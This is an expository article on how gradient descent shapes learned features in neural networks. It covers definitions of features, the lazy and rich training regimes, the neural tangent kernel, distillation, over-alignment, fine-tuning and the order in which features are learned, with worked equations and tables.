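# How gradient descent shapes the features neural networks learn, and what this means for generalisation

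## What is a learned feature, and why does it matter for generalisation?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the label "car". A training procedure called gradient descent changes the weights in small steps until the outputs match the known right answers for a set of examples. During training, the network comes to respond to certain patterns in the input, such as an edge, a texture or the round outline of a wheel, and to base its output on them. These patterns are its features. Generalisation is the network's performance on inputs that were not used in training. Researchers often credit the success of neural networks to their learned features, but Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues note in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) that it remains unclear which features networks learn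 and how training produces them.

### From weights to predictions

A network with two layers is enough to show the machinery. Its input $x$ is a list of numbers, for instance pixel values, and its score for class $i$ is

$$F_i(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{m} a_{i,r}\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x).$$

Each of the $m$ hidden units, or neurons, has a weight vector $w_r$ of the same length as the input. The product $w_r\cdot x$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the input contains the pattern stored in $w_r$. The function $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinearity, very often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The unit's activation is $\sigma(w_r\cdot x)$, and the weight $a_{i,r}$ sets how strongly that activation counts for or against class $i$. The raw score $F_i(x)$ is the logit of class $i$.

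The softmax turns logits into probabilities: $p_i = e^{F_i}/\sum_j e^{F_j}$. If a picture gets the logits 5 for "car", 2 for "truck" and 0 for "cat", the probabilities are about 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. The cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of how wrong these probabilities are, is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The loss is 0.055 if the picture shows a car and about 5 if it shows a cat.

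Gradient descent lowers the average loss over the training examples. Writing $\theta$ for all the weights together, one step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where the gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time. For a single example, working the derivative through the two-layer network gives the change to one hidden unit:

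$$w_r \leftarrow w_r + \eta\,\Big[\sum_i \big(\mathbb{1}[i=y]-p_i\big)\,a_{i,r}\Big]\,\sigma'(w_r\cdot x)\,x.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[i=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Features come from the fact that the change to $w_r$ is a multiple of the input $x$. Over many examples, whatever the pictures of a class have in common adds up in the weight vector, while what differs from picture to picture tends to cancel. The bracket shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident and correct, so an example that the network already fits well hardly changes the weights.

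Before training, the program draws each weight at random from a bell curve centred on zero. If all hidden units began with the same weights, they would receive the same updates and remain copies of one another. A random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

The training error is the share of training examples that the trained network gets wrong. The test error is the same share on examples held back from training, and it estimates the quantity that matters, the probability of a mistake on a new example. A standard benchmark is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 colour photographs for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks.

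### What counts as a feature

A network can recognise a car by its wheels, its windows or its headlights. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) uses this example to explain multi-view data: most photographs of cars show all of these features, and any one is enough for the right label. But a car facing the camera may show no wheels, and another car's headlights may look a little like a cat's eyes. Two networks could therefore label nearly every car correctly while relying on different features, and their labels would differ only on photographs where a feature is missing or misleading.

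So far, a feature has meant a pattern in the input that a network detects and uses to produce its output. Researchers need a more exact definition to prove or measure anything, and they use several different ones.

In theoretical work a feature is usually a direction in input space. Allen-Zhu and Li give every class two features, and all the features are unit vectors at right angles to each other. They build each artificial image out of patches, and a patch that carries a feature is that vector multiplied by a strength, plus noise. A network has learned the feature $v$ when the weight vector of some hidden unit lines up with it, so that $w_r\cdot v$ is large. This definition is precise enough to prove theorems about, but it requires knowing the directions beforehand, and nobody can write down the vector for "wheel" in real photographs.

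Researchers who study trained networks often start with the activation of a single unit. Early work on image classifiers suggested that individual units encode attributes such as *red* or *vertical edge*, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). But many units respond strongly to two or more unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, which may spread over many units. It also adds a causal test, in which raising or suppressing the structure should change the behaviour connected with the concept.

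A third meaning of "feature" is useful for comparing networks. Unit 17 of one network has no particular relation to unit 17 of another, so Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, look for groups of activations that vary together. They run several trained networks on the same images, record the activations of the last hidden layer, and use principal component analysis to reduce each network's activations to their main directions of variation. They then correlate each network's components with those of every other network. Components that correlate strongly enough, positively or negatively, are grouped into a cluster that counts as one feature. No one needs to name the pattern or know it in advance, but the researcher chooses the correlation threshold, and a correlation between two networks does not by itself establish that either network's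 output depends on the component.

These definitions pick out different objects, and Jiang and colleagues wrote that the community had no agreed definition beyond toy models. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses within interpretability research alone (single neurons, directions in activation space, elements of a dictionary that a second network learns from the activations, and components of circuits) and attributes the variety to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis. Some of the confusion arises simply because "feature" sometimes refers to a part of the network and sometimes to a property of the input, as Williams and colleagues point out. They borrow a distinction from philosophy between the vehicle of a representation (here, the part of the network) and its content (the property of the input). Questions about generalisation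 naturally begin with the content, since it is the pattern that may or may not appear in new data, although the vehicle is what an experimenter can measure.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that the definition of feature learning is much debated, but that all sides accept that it requires the hidden activations on a given input to change from their initial values during training. This rules out the lazy regime, in which the weights barely move and the network only recombines the features it had at the start, and leaves the rich regime, in which the weights move enough to create new features.

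The requirement that features change during training is easy to meet. Theorists who state it formally do so for networks of infinite width, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) observes that any network of finite width meets it trivially. In practice, the size of the change matters. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) gives a stricter definition, in which change is one of several conditions. Another is that the learned features can approximately express the function to be learned. The stricter definition is useful because a network that merely memorises its training examples also changes its activations.

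### Why a perfect fit explains so little

Memorisation is a real concern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with one drawn at random, so one frog might be labelled a truck and the next a ship. They then trained standard networks on these labels without changing any settings. One network, a small version of the Inception image classifier, had about 1.6 million weights, or 33 for every training image.

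| Inception on CIFAR-10, no regularisers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random labels | 100% | 9.78% |

With ten classes, a test accuracy of 9.78% is no better than guessing, yet the network had fitted all 50,000 random training labels perfectly. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. Other networks gave similar results, and some also fitted images made of random noise. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in Inception.

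The result caused a stir because it undermined the standard explanation of generalisation. Statistical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error when the set of functions a method can choose from is limited enough. Networks have too many weights to meet this condition on paper, but gradient descent might reach only a modest part of what they can express. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) why the experiment rules this out. If the reachable set were modest, training error on random labels would have been high, and it was not. Regularisers, the deliberate restraints that practitioners add to training, don't account for most of the accuracy either. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random cropping of the images together raised test accuracy on the true labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%. These findings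 don't refute the theory, because its guarantees hold for the worst possible data, and a very flexible method may still do well on data that happen to suit it.

The experiment does show that the training score cannot explain accuracy on new data. The same network, trained by the same procedure to the same perfect score, made good predictions when the labels were true and worthless ones when they were random. Part of the difference lies in the data, since random labels contain no pattern to learn. But true labels are not a full explanation, because many different functions fit the correctly labelled training set perfectly and still disagree on other inputs.

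Suppose a linear model is trained on one picture of a car, in which the wheel pattern has strength 2 and the headlight pattern has strength 1, and the correct output is 1. The weights (0.5, 0), which use only the wheels, fit perfectly. So do the weights (0, 1), which use only the headlights, and infinitely many mixtures of the two. On a new picture of a car seen head-on, with wheel strength 0 and headlight strength 1, the wheel-only model outputs 0 and the headlight-only model outputs 1. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the training input (2, 1) to the weights, so if they start at zero, they end at (0.4, 0.2). This is the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, and it outputs 0.2 on the new picture.

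That answer comes from the training procedure, since the training data are equally consistent with others. Any explanation of generalisation must therefore include which of the perfect fits training selects, and in a network that creates its own features, this selection includes which features it creates. How much the selection explains is a separate question. Many proposals hold that gradient descent selects *simple* functions and that simple functions generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that they know of no theorem tying the simplicity of one selected function to its accuracy on new data; the theorems in the older theory concern the simplicity of a whole set of functions. Saying that a network has learned "good" features would explain just as little, unless someone can specify those features without first looking at the test error.

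So far we have assumed that new examples come from the same source as the training examples, with the same frequencies. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is used on. If head-on views are rare in both the training and test photographs, a network that relies on wheels can have a low test error. The same network, with its weights unchanged, may have a large error on images from a camera that faces oncoming traffic. The usual test error doesn't reveal this problem because the test examples have the same gaps as the training set.

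### Single networks, ensembles and students

The plainest object of study is a single network trained on hard labels, each of which names one class and nothing else. An ensemble is several networks trained separately whose outputs are averaged:

$$G(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}F^{(k)}(x).$$

In the version that matters most here, the $K$ networks share an architecture and training data and differ only in their random seeds. Practitioners average either the logits or the probabilities. Either way, each prediction takes $K$ times as much computation as it would with a single network.

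Knowledge distillation began as a way to avoid the computation needed to run an ensemble. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) train one network, the student, to match the outputs of a teacher, which may be an ensemble or one large network. The student's targets are soft labels, which give a probability to every class. They reasoned that the probabilities a teacher gives to incorrect classes carry information that a hard label, which names only one class, leaves out. For example, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

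The difficulty is that a confident teacher's small probabilities barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits $z_i$ by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$q_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax. At $T=4$ the earlier logits of 5, 2 and 0 give about 0.57 for "car", 0.27 for "truck" and 0.16 for "cat", compared with 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006 at $T=1$. The order stays the same, but the resemblance to a truck now has more influence on training. The student trains at the teacher's temperature and is then used at $T=1$. When the true labels are available, its loss is a weighted average of the cross-entropy with the soft labels and the cross-entropy with the true labels, which usually has a much smaller weight. Because the gradients from the soft labels shrink roughly as $1/T^2$, Hinton and colleagues multiply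 that part of the loss by $T^2$ to keep the two parts in balance. At very high temperatures, the procedure amounts to matching the teacher's logits directly, provided each network's logits have been shifted to average zero on every example.

In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture and size as its teacher, and often trains on the same images. If the student turns out more accurate, the improvement must come from the soft labels or the student's own random initialisation.

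## When does gradient descent learn new features at all?

A network's training loss can fall to zero without its hidden units learning to detect any new patterns. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named this behaviour lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. They showed that the scale of a model's output causes it, and that almost any model trained by gradient descent can be made to behave this way.

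### The linearised network

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be a network with a single output, and let $\theta_0$ be its weights before training. As long as the weights stay near $\theta_0$, a first-order approximation holds:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The gradient is with respect to the weights, and each entry is the rate at which the output on $x$ changes with one weight. The right-hand side is the linearised network, which is linear in the weights but can depend on $x$ in a complicated way.

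In the linearised network, the entries of $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ act as a fixed set of features, and training only sets their coefficients. For the two-layer network $\sum_r a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x)$, these features are $\sigma(w_r\cdot x)$ for each output weight and $a_r\,\sigma'(w_r\cdot x)\,x$ for each hidden unit, all computed with the random initial weights. Training can combine them to make the output depend on wheels, but it cannot produce a hidden unit tuned to wheels.

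Now take one training step on an example $x'$ with target $y'$ and loss $\tfrac12(f-y')^2$. The weights change by $-\eta\,(f(x')-y')\,\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$. Putting this into the linearised network gives the change in the output on any other input $x$:

$$-\eta\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)\,K(x,x'),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0).$$

The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It is large when the same weights influence the output on both inputs, so it determines how far a correction on one picture carries over to another. After any number of steps the linearised network has the form

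$$f(x)=f(x;\theta_0)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,K(x,x_i),$$

with one coefficient for each of the $n$ training examples. The labels affect the coefficients and nothing else, because the initial weights have already fixed which pictures count as similar. In the rich regime the gradients drift during training, so the similarity measure itself adapts to the task.

### Why the scale of the output matters

Every smooth network behaves like its linearisation for the first few steps. A network is lazy if it still does so when training stops. A model with one weight can show what determines whether a network is lazy. Suppose the model is $f=\alpha(w^2-1)$, and training starts at $w=1$, where the output is 0, and stops when the output is 1. At that point, $w^2=1+1/\alpha$.

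| | $\alpha=100$ | $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Final weight | 1.005 | 3.32 |
| Gradient $2\alpha w$, start to end | 200 to 201 | 0.20 to 0.66 |
| Final weight according to the linearised model | 1.005 | 6 |
| True output at that weight | 1.0025 | 3.5 |

With $\alpha=100$, a tiny change in the weight is enough to reach the target, and the gradient changes by half a per cent, so the linearised model is almost exact. With $\alpha=0.1$, the weight has to move so far that the gradient more than triples, and the linearised model overshoots the target by a factor of 3.5.

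Chizat and colleagues derived a general criterion for the squared loss. Training is lazy when

$$\kappa=\|f_0-y\|\,\frac{\|\nabla^2 f\|}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

is much smaller than 1, where $f_0$ is the initial output, $y$ the target and $\nabla^2 f$ the curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. In the one-weight model $\kappa=1/(2\alpha)$, which is 0.005 for $\alpha=100$ and 5 for $\alpha=0.1$. The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so a network with a large $\kappa$ may still turn out lazy.

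Two adjustments make such comparisons fair in real networks. The experimenter subtracts the network's initial output, which a large $\alpha$ would otherwise magnify, and scales the learning rate as $1/\alpha^2$. Without the second adjustment, as *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) points out, networks with a large $\alpha$ take steps that are too big and networks with a small $\alpha$ take too long to train. Larger initial weights also make training lazier, because they increase the scale of the output. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no additive constants, doubling all the initial weights multiplies the output by $2^L$.

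Simon and colleagues illustrate both regimes with a small network. A teacher network with three hidden units labels two-dimensional inputs, and a student with 200 hidden units learns to match it. The student's output is $\frac{\alpha}{200}\sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x)$. With $\alpha=0.1$, its weight vectors grow substantially and turn until they cluster around the teacher's three directions. With $\alpha=30$, they hardly move, even though the loss falls. The experiment reproduces one by Chizat and colleagues, who also ran a version with 100-dimensional inputs and 1,000 training examples. In that version, the test loss rose with the scale of the initial weights and levelled off at the linearised model's test loss. The lazy networks still had a higher test loss when training was stopped at the best moment.

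### Infinite width

Whether a very wide network trains lazily depends on how its output is scaled down as hidden units are added. Theorists first observed lazy training in such networks, and for a while it seemed to result from width alone. Suppose a network's output is the sum of contributions from $m$ hidden units, each with weights of ordinary size, multiplied by a scaling factor.

With a factor of $m^{-1/2}$, the random contributions partly cancel and the initial output is of order 1. If each of the $m$ units shifts its unscaled contribution by $\delta$ in the same direction, the output changes by $m\cdot m^{-1/2}\,\delta=\sqrt{m}\,\delta$, so changing the output by 1 only requires $\delta=1/\sqrt m$. This shift is 0.01 in a network with 10,000 units, and it goes to zero as the width goes to infinity. The infinite-width limit is called the lazy limit, and in it the NTK stays constant.

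With a factor of $m^{-1}$, the same sum gives a change of $\delta$, so every unit has to move by about 1 however many there are. The initial output vanishes as the width grows, but the features change. Networks with this scaling are called mean-field networks, because theorists can describe the units by a probability distribution instead of following each one. The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, extends the idea to networks of any depth by specifying how initial weights and learning rates should depend on width. Simon and colleagues' student is consistent with this. Its factor is $\alpha/200$, which equals $1/\sqrt{200}$ when $\alpha$ is about 14, so $\alpha = 30$ is on the lazy side of that value and $\alpha = 0.1$ is far on the feature-learning side.

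*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the conclusion that nothing is learned in the lazy limit. Under its proposed definition, features carry statistical correlations between data points and evolve even though each unit's activation stays at its initial value. This conflicts with the minimum requirement that Simon and colleagues say all sides accept. Accepting the new definition would not change any prediction, however, because the trained network would still be a sum of fixed kernel terms.

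### What lazy theory explains

Lazy training turns an intractable problem into linear regression. This explains why very large networks reach zero training loss so easily, since the loss of a linear model has no bad local minima. According to Simon and colleagues, the linear model also shows how a network's architecture favours some functions over others, predicts average test error once the structure of the data is known, and reproduces the way error falls as data and models grow. But it tends to overestimate how many examples a real network needs.

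The comparison on real photographs is less clear-cut than people often suggest. Chizat and colleagues trained widened versions of two standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with $\alpha=10^7$, and compared the results with those of a published method that uses fixed random features.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
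| ResNet-18, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Fixed random features | not reported | 84.2% |
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |

Part of the 28-point gap between the two versions of VGG-11 comes from unfinished training, so the whole gap can't be credited to learned features. The linearised networks had not fitted their training images, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a badly conditioned problem, in which gradient descent makes very slow progress along some directions. The method with random features shows that a fixed set of features can do much better than 61.7%. It is still about five to seven points behind the standard networks, but those were also trained on altered copies of the training images, which the random-feature method did not use. The VGG-11 experiment does establish that well-performing networks of this kind are far from lazy,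 so lazy theory cannot explain their accuracy.

### Can a network learn features too strongly?

If lazy networks generalise worse, it makes sense to push training as far as possible towards the rich regime. Many theorists have advised this, while noting that stronger feature learning takes longer. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) tested the advice on image classifiers in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*. They multiplied the network's output by $c$, divided the learning rate by $c$, and defined feature learning strength as $1/c$, so a smaller $c$ means stronger feature learning.

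They trained VGG19 and three sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They used plain SGD for 80 epochs (passes through the data), without altered copies of the images, weight decay or a learning-rate schedule, and kept only settings in which all three random seeds reached at least 99% training accuracy. In every network, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate value of $c$. For one network on CIFAR-100, the best accuracy was 53.57% with the usual $c=1$ and 59.76% with $c=1/16$.

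The reported figures are the highest test accuracies reached at any time during training, so they somewhat overstate accuracy in all settings. In a check on one ResNet, the best $c$ stayed the same when Yeom and colleagues used separate validation images to decide when to stop training. On artificial dog pictures whose variety they could control, a well-chosen $c$ also helped more as the task got harder. The experiments don't show how much of the benefit remains in ordinary practice, where training includes the aids that they switched off.

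Their explanation starts from a simple classification problem in which the examples of two classes form two round clouds, centred on $s$ and $-s$, where $s$ is a vector of length 1. The best classifier uses only the direction $s$. A two-layer ReLU network with very small initial weights learns this problem in two phases. At first, its outputs are close to zero, and the weight vector of each active hidden unit turns towards the average of the training examples in one class. Then the weights grow and the loss falls, while the directions of the weight vectors stay roughly the same.

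However, the average of a limited number of noisy examples does not point exactly along $s$. The smaller the initial weights, the more closely the units line up with that average, including its error. Yeom and colleagues call this "over-alignment". If the noise has standard deviation 0.5 in every direction, a classifier that uses $s$ misclassifies 2.3% of new examples, and one that points 30 degrees away from $s$ misclassifies 4.2%. With larger initial weights, the final direction can differ more from the average. This allows better directions, but also many worse ones that happen to fit the training examples, which is ordinary overfitting.

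Yeom and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error with one term for over-alignment, which falls as the initial weights grow, and one for overfitting, which rises. The bound is lowest at an intermediate weight size. Their simulations with 50 examples in 128 dimensions showed a U-shaped curve for the error itself, which the bound alone does not prove. The theorem also assumes unusually tidy training data, in which any two examples of the same class point in broadly similar directions and any two of different classes point in opposing ones.

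With enough data, the class average converges to $s$, over-alignment disappears, and the strongest feature learning works best. Weaker feature learning can therefore be best only when data is limited. The theory predicts that the best $c$ shrinks as the training set and network width grow, and small convolutional networks followed this scaling closely.

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, reach a related conclusion with exact formulas. They take a deep linear network with mean-field scaling, let its width go to infinity and train it for a single step. Before the step, the similarity between two inputs at any layer is just the similarity of the inputs themselves, collected in a matrix $K_x$ with one row and column per training example. After the step, the matrix at layer $\ell$ is

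$$K_x+\frac{\eta^2 d_\ell}{n^2}\,K_x\,y\,y^{\top}K_x,\qquad d_\ell=\frac{\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)}{6},$$

where $y$ lists the $n$ targets. The added term corresponds to stretching the inputs along one direction, the sum of the training inputs weighted by their targets. For targets of $+1$ and $-1$ that is the difference between the class totals, so it is closely related to the averages that attract the hidden units in Yeom and colleagues' problem. The stretch is much stronger in deep layers, since $d_\ell$ is 1 in the first layer, 14 in the third and 385 in the tenth.

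Bhandarkar and Hanin test whether the new feature helps by fitting a ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to the features before and after the step. The fit after the step is the earlier fit multiplied by a constant of at least 1. The penalty shrinks all predictions, and the learned feature scales them up again. This corrects the useful part of the prediction but also amplifies the noise.

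Which effect wins depends on the data. In their model the inputs have $D$ dimensions and variance 1 in every direction except one, where it is $1+\gamma$. The number $\rho$ measures how well this special direction agrees with the direction that determines the target, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the targets. Let $\psi=n/D$, which has to be below 1, and let $r=(1+\gamma\psi)/(1-\psi)$. The step is certain to lower the best achievable test error if

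$$\frac{r^2}{\gamma(1+\gamma)}<\frac{\rho^2}{\sigma^2}<\frac{r^3}{\gamma(1+\gamma)}.$$

For $\psi=0.5$ and $\gamma=10$, $r$ is 12 and the window runs from about 1.3 to 15.7. An alignment of $\rho=0.6$ with $\sigma=0.5$ gives 1.44, which is just inside the window. Outside the window, a benefit is possible but the theorem does not guarantee it. If the inputs have no special direction, or if that direction is irrelevant to the target, no step size beats a well-tuned ridge regression on the original inputs. These results cover one step in a linear network, so they don't apply to features that only emerge later. They do show that adapting features to the targets does not help on all data.

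### Is fine-tuning lazy?

Most language models are pretrained on a large body of text, which builds their features, and then fine-tuned for a task. Laziness has a different meaning in fine-tuning, because the model starts with good features from pretraining. A lazy model would recombine these features without adding new ones.

The criterion $\kappa$ gives a reason to expect this, because it contains the distance between the initial output and the target, which may be small for a pretrained model. In the one-weight model with $\alpha=0.1$, changing the target from 1 to 0.001 means the weight moves only to 1.005, exactly as far as it moved with $\alpha=100$ and the original target. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar argument for language models. To judge a film review, one can append an unfinished sentence such as "It was"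 and train the model to fill in "great" or "terrible". A good pretrained model can nearly do this before fine-tuning. If one instead attaches a new output layer with random weights, the initial error is large and the argument no longer applies.

In experiments on 14 language tasks, Malladi and colleagues found that the NTK of the pretrained model performed well only when the task came with a meaningful prompt. In those cases, the kernel often also described how fine-tuning proceeded.

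Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty, with strength $\lambda$, on the distance between the fine-tuned and the pretrained weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, by a method called LoRA that trains only a small set of added weights. These are the results for classifying the sentiment of sentences, at one moment during fine-tuning:

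| Penalty $\lambda$ | Distance moved by the weights | Difference from the linearised model's outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 3.331 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.336 | 2.303 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 89.3% |

With $\lambda=10$ the weights moved less than a seventh as far as without a penalty, and accuracy barely fell, so this task evidently doesn't require large movements. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also conclude that the penalty makes the linearised model a good description, but the table gives weaker support for this. The difference between the two models' outputs fell by only about a sixth, and at $\lambda=0.5$ it was larger than with no penalty.

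Work on newer models suggests something between the two regimes. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the NTK of a language model changes during fine-tuning but its direction remains stable. The pattern of similarities between examples persists while its overall strength may grow, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly amplifies existing features. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model is rewarded for answers that a program can check. Both the weights and the outputs moved along nearly straight lines, so extrapolating the weights, with regular returns to actual training, matched the performance of full training with less computation. A lazy model would move like this, but so could a model whose hidden activations change at a steady rate. Distinguishing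 between them would require measuring those activations or the NTK itself.

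## In what order are features learned?

A network in the rich regime rarely learns all its features at once. If its initial weights are small, its loss often alternates between long, nearly flat stretches and sharp drops, and each drop corresponds to a new feature. The order is best understood in deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between. Such a network can compute only linear functions, but its training dynamics are nonlinear because the weights of different layers multiply each other.

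### Strong components come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training of these networks under two assumptions. One is that the inputs are whitened, so that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. Everything a linear network can learn from the data then sits in one matrix $\Sigma$, the average product of outputs and inputs. Suppose that two inputs measure how pointed and how floppy an animal's ears look, and that two outputs are scores for "cat" and "dog":

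$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.5\\1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix}=4\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+1\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into components that each link one input pattern to one output pattern. The input patterns are at right angles to each other, and so are the output patterns. Each component's singular value is its strength. Here the component of strength 4 links ears of any kind to higher scores for both animals. The component of strength 1 links pointed rather than floppy ears to "cat" rather than "dog". The features in this theory are the input patterns.

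The other assumption is that the initial weights already line up with these components. A two-layer network then has a separate input weight $a$ and output weight $b$ for each component, and the strength it has learned so far is $u=ab$. With very small steps, gradient descent on the squared loss changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-u),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-u),$$

where $s$ is the true strength. If $a$ and $b$ start equal, they stay equal, so $u=a^2$ and

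$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u).$$

The factor $s-u$ is the remaining error. The factor $u$ appears because the gradient of each weight contains the other weight, so a component that the network barely represents grows very slowly. Starting from $u_0$, the solution is an S-shaped curve,

$$u(t)=\frac{s}{1+(s/u_0-1)\,e^{-2st}},$$

which reaches half its final height at $t=\ln(s/u_0-1)/(2s)$. With $u_0=0.001$, this happens at about $t=1.04$ for the component of strength 4 and at $t=3.45$ for the component of strength 1. The loss, $\tfrac12(4-u_1)^2+\tfrac12(1-u_2)^2$, falls in two stages:

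| Time | Strong component $u_1$ | Weak component $u_2$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.01 | 3.12 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

At $t=2$ the network classifies the input as an animal but gives "cat" and "dog" nearly equal scores. A single layer trained on the same data would not go through this stage, because its equation is $du/dt=s-u$ and every component is half-learned at $t=0.69$, whatever its strength $s$. With whitened inputs, the order comes entirely from multiplying the layers together.

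### Why the loss stalls

Training stops wherever the gradient is zero. In the example, this happens when each component is either absent or fully learned, at four points: $(u_1,u_2)=(0,0)$, $(4,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(4,1)$. Only the last is a minimum. The others are saddle points, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Near $(4,0)$, for instance, the loss is approximately $\tfrac12-ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are the weights of the weak component. It falls if both weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs.

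Small initial weights place the network next to the saddle at $(0,0)$. The strong component grows faster and moves the network to $(4,0)$, where it stays until the weak component has grown large enough to have an effect. Smaller initial weights make each plateau longer. Reducing $u_0$ from 0.001 to 0.000001 delays the half-way time from 1.04 to 1.90 for the strong component and from 3.45 to 6.91 for the weak one. With $u_0=0.5$ there are no stages, because the weak component is already half-learned at the start.

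Real networks start with random weights, which do not line up with the components. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, proved that small weights come to line up with them during training. While all weights are tiny, their parts along a component of strength $s$ grow like $e^{st}$. If these parts start with size $\epsilon$, by the time those along the strongest component reach order 1, the others have only reached about $\epsilon^{1-s_2/s_1}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two largest strengths. With $s_1=4$, $s_2=1$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, that is about 0.006.

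### What "simple" means in each architecture

Researchers often say that networks learn simple functions before complex ones, which explains little without a definition of "simple". Zhang, Saxe and Latham measure a function's simplicity by the number of units a network would need to compute it, where the kind of unit depends on the architecture.

| Architecture | Unit | What increases during training |
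|---|---|---|
| Linear network | Hidden neuron | The number of components (the rank) |
| ReLU network | Hidden neuron | The number of kinks in the function |
| Convolutional network | Kernel, a small filter that slides across the image | The number of distinct kernels |
| Self-attention model | Attention head, which combines information from different positions in a text | The number of heads in use |

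Part of the argument covers all these architectures, at any depth. If a narrow network has reached a point with zero gradient, adding a unit whose weights are all zero doesn't change the function it computes and, in these architectures, keeps the gradient at zero. A narrow network's best solution is therefore also a stationary point for every wider network, usually a saddle. Paths also connect these points. Identical units stay identical during training, so a wide network that starts with duplicate units continues to behave like a narrower one.

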